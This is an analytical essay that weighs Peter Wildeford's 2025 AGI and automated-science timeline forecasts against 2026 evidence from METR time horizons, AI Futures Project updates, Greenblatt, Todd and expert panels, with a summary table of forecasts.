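A forecaster who reports predictions together with their results can leave out the ones that failed, and the GPT-5 footnote alone is not enough to rule this out. There is no sign that Wildeford did this, and he withdrew the 10-gigawatt forecast openly. His contest results are less prone to this problem because the organisers choose the questions and keep the answers.

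METR also affects the sample because it doesn't measure every notable model. In the spring of 2026, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By then, a forecast like the one for GPT-5 would have been much harder to score, while time horizons were growing faster than the long-run trend.

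## Wildeford's dates for AGI and the evidence of 2026

All of Wildeford's known dates for AGI are from 2025, before the faster growth in time horizons was well established. In his August post on GPT-5, he gave a median date of 2033 without defining AGI. In October he wrote "We're not getting AGI in 2027", rejecting the year that the AI 2027 scenario had made famous. In November he forecast a different milestone, automated science, with a 90% interval of four to 20 years, while AI companies were talking of three years.

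That interval runs from late 2029 to late 2045 and excludes the companies' date. If Wildeford split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave automated science less than a 5% chance of arriving within three years. A bell curve fitted to his interval on a logarithmic scale has its median in autumn 2034. A curve with the same spread centered on mid-2033 would put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 1%, which fits the blunt wording from October.

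He may have thought early dates more likely than that curve implies. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that Metaculus forecasters had the same median of 2033 in February 2026 but put 25% on AGI by 2029.

Wildeford's last known median date for AGI is 2033, but it may not be his current one. No AGI date that he gave in 2026 has been found, though he may have given one in his newsletter or in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026). The published notes for that April episode list an 11-minute chapter on "AGI policy timelines" but don't give a year for AGI.

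Wildeford may have moved his AGI date at least once. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares 15 forecasters and groups, and lists him among those whose dates moved later between 2025 and 2026, but it shows his dates only as icons on a chart. In August 2025 he described 2033 as unchanged, so he must have moved his date either earlier that year or afterwards. If it was afterwards, his median at the turn of the year was later than 2033. FutureSearch also reports that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, but does not say whether Wildeford was one of them.

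### Why GPT-5 left the date at 2033

According to Wildeford, until about 2023 companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger. They put more data and computing power into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were each supposed to use about ten times as much effective computing power as the model before. By that pattern GPT-5 would have needed ten times as much as GPT-4.5, and Wildeford doubted that OpenAI would have that much before the end of 2025, when the first phase of its Stargate data-centre project was due.

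By 2025 companies had three ways to improve a model besides pre-training. They could do more reinforcement learning, let the model compute for longer before it answered, or improve its scaffolding, which includes tools such as web search or a calculator. Wildeford compared this to a rocket whose first stage, pre-training, had burned out while the later stages were still firing.

Wildeford's picture of AI progress as a multi-stage rocket explains why he trusted the trend. A forecaster could extend the trend without knowing which method was driving progress, whereas one who credited all progress to pre-training would have expected a stall after GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing.

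Wildeford also used GPT-5 to test whether reinforcement learning could be scaled up very quickly. Some people had concluded that it could when OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, with scores far above expectations. If they were right, GPT-5, released eight months later, should have been far ahead of every other model. But it was behind Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and behind Grok 4 on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles. It set records on the FrontierMath mathematics test and on METR's tasks, but those results were roughly on trend. Wildeford concluded that GPT-5 does "rule out that RL scaling can unfold rapidly".

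"Rule out" was too strong, as the rest of his own post shows. He argued that OpenAI had built GPT-5 for ordinary users, about 98% of whom paid nothing, and had prioritized speed, cost and reliability. He guessed from its response speed that its base model was fairly small, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. A low-cost product for 700 million people is a poor test of how far reinforcement learning can go. GPT-5 was therefore good evidence that no explosion had happened by August 2025, but much weaker evidence of what a company could do if it put capability first.

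Wildeford didn't know whether pre-training was finished or whether OpenAI had merely chosen a faster base model. He wondered what would happen if OpenAI completed Stargate, scaled all four methods tenfold and called the result GPT-6. He also still doubted whether skill at checkable problems carries over to other work.

### Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drew a similar lesson from GPT-5 two weeks after its release. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two. But he also estimated that the doubling time had fallen to about 135 days in 2025, from 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. That made progress perhaps 50% faster than its long-run rate, whereas Wildeford thought AI was moving exactly as fast as he had expected.

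Greenblatt then extrapolated with a doubling time of 170 days and got 80% reliability on month-long tasks in four years. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, and a work month is about 400 times as long. That is 8.6 doublings, which take about four years at 170 days each. Redwood Research treats reaching that level, around August 2029, as the point when automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. Greenblatt wasn't confident in extrapolating that far ahead. His milestone is well short of AGI, so his 2029 date and Wildeford's 2033 date could both be right.

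In Redwood Research's 2026 post about easily checked software tasks, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

The AI Futures Project made two relevant changes to its forecasts in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a straight-line extrapolation, that lower requirement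 alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

By August the group trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer a method that starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, so that zero means no speed-up, and extrapolate how the remainder doubles over time. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. After four doublings it is 8, which means engineers are nine times as fast. Their objection to time horizons applies even more to Wildeford's spring model, which needs a task length for AGI itself.

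The larger move came in November, after METR had studied the pace of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use these figures to calculate that AI speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7 (two to the power 0.8), which they place five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range, so AI might be adding a fifth to the speed of research or more than doubling it.

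All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. That milestone is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, so the forecast contradicts Wildeford's statement of October 2025.

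In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people were catching up with evidence they had had for months.

| Made in | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Wildeford | AGI | median 2033 |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | Month-long software tasks at 80% | about August 2029, at 170 days per doubling |
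| November 2025 | Wildeford | Automated science | 90% interval from late 2029 to late 2045 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus | AGI, with four conditions | median 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | median mid-2028 |
| 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | a little under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
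| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI that matches top experts at nearly everything | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |

### How the 2025 claims have fared

Wildeford's claim about reinforcement learning has held up worst. *METR Time Horizons* reports, in figures revised in January 2026, that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted curves to older data on four measures of progress and checked which curves best predicted newer results. It found that three of the four measures had accelerated, and it links the change to reasoning models, which reinforcement learning produces. Wildeford was right that GPT-5 itself was not a leap, but fast gains from the new methods were possible, and some were already under way when he wrote.

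The 80% time horizon is a more reliable check than the 50% one because METR has more tasks of that length. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August 2025, and by April 2026 the record was three hours. A doubling every seven months would have given about 55 minutes by then, and Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days would have given a little over an hour. The actual increase implies a doubling time of under three months, though some of the increase may come from METR's change of tasks in January.

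At the 50% level, the 24 hours that Cotra had forecast for the end of the year already looked too low by March.

The three-hour figure comes from Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the broadest scoring of forecasters so far. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined had expected AI to reach that level only at the end of 2026. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it had already scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

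Todd's explanation for his errors probably applies to Wildeford too. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or fall back to the old rate, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the two. Progress then stayed on the faster trend. Wildeford hasn't published the doubling time behind his 2033 date, but if he leaned towards the slower trend, his median should now be earlier.

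How much earlier AGI would arrive depends on the time horizon it requires. If it requires an 80% time horizon of a work year, roughly 2,000 hours, getting there from three hours in April 2026 needs 9.4 doublings. That would take until autumn 2031 at seven months per doubling and until mid-2029 at four. The same calculation from March 2025 gave late 2032 at seven months per doubling. So even if growth immediately fell back to that older rate, the higher starting point would bring the date forward by more than a year.

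The recent pace could well fall back. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company that spends 1% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can increase that fiftyfold without a bigger budget, but once the share reaches half, it can only double. In Wildeford's terms, another rocket stage would then be running out. Todd still saw AI on the faster trend in October, but the argument remains sound and is the best reason not to assume the recent pace will last for years. Even so, the post gives a median of only three years to AGI.

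Todd predicted in March 2025 that all four methods would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. This partly answers the question of whether pre-training was dead. 80,000 Hours' July podcast episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), adds that inference scaling, or using more computation while answering, wasn't as big as people had believed. Progress therefore seems to depend less on using ever more computation per answer than it appeared to in 2025.

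Nobody can score the dates themselves yet. "We're not getting AGI in 2027" could still prove wrong until the end of that year, and the evidence since October 2025 has made that more likely. Wildeford's interval for automated science doesn't begin until late 2029. Todd reckons that what company leaders promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Stretching the companies' three-year forecast in the same proportion gives three to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2034. Most of that range falls within the earlier half of Wildeford's interval, though the correction comes from much shorter forecasts and may not carry over.

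Science has come closest to automation in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and new discoveries, but the gap turned out to be narrow in mathematics. Because mathematicians need no laboratory and can check a proof line by line, these results are weak evidence of how soon AI could run a research programme in medicine, where each answer takes a clinical trial.

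### The gap between checkable and messy work

The best argument for a date in the 2030s is that nearly all of this evidence may be accurate without showing that AI will soon be able to do most jobs. The largest gains are in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which it can't do in most jobs. If skill at checkable work carries over only weakly to other work, AI could become superhuman at coding and still be mediocre at management.

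Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this picture. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and was praising them as "alien tools" two months later. Karpathy was talking about coding. Wiblin finds the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it looks, since models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and the episode discusses their trouble running a business. METR's poor opinion of the evaluations that models designed for its November update supports his view. Todd emphasizes that progress is underestimated, but he sees no large effects on GDP or employment yet.

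Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies the argument to the AI Futures Project. METR's study of Anthropic concerns the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI late can accept that this automation is close, because they doubt how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that matches experts in every field. They think that step needs data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect however clever the researcher is. METR's findings don't address that step. Tadepalli, who had earlier published an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, also suspects that more computing power for experiments drove part of the acceleration. To the extent that it did, the acceleration is not self-reinforcing.

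Mowshowitz takes the opposite view of that step. He expects that once AI can do AI research better than people, it will quite soon build systems that can do everything else. Such an AI might, for instance, find training methods that need far fewer examples, so the scarcity of data on negotiations or business plans would matter much less. No such AI exists yet, so neither side has direct evidence.

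Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027 and AGI follows five and a half years later, in mid-2033. If AI research ran at only twice its historical speed throughout, which is METR's central estimate for Anthropic today, that period would contain about 11 years of ordinary progress. For AGI to still take that long, the messy part of human work would have to be very hard, or limited by things that faster research can't supply, such as clinical trials and years of feedback from real businesses. That is possible, but it is a much bigger claim than Wildeford needed in August 2025, when he could reach 2033 by expecting the old trend to continue.

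Some forecasters still expect AGI much later than Wildeford does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when a panel expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ran from 2039 to 2065, entirely later than Wildeford's median.

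The panel's shorter-term forecasts are a reason to discount those dates. Its median expert expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. AI could do three-hour tasks at that reliability in April 2026, and if the length doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.
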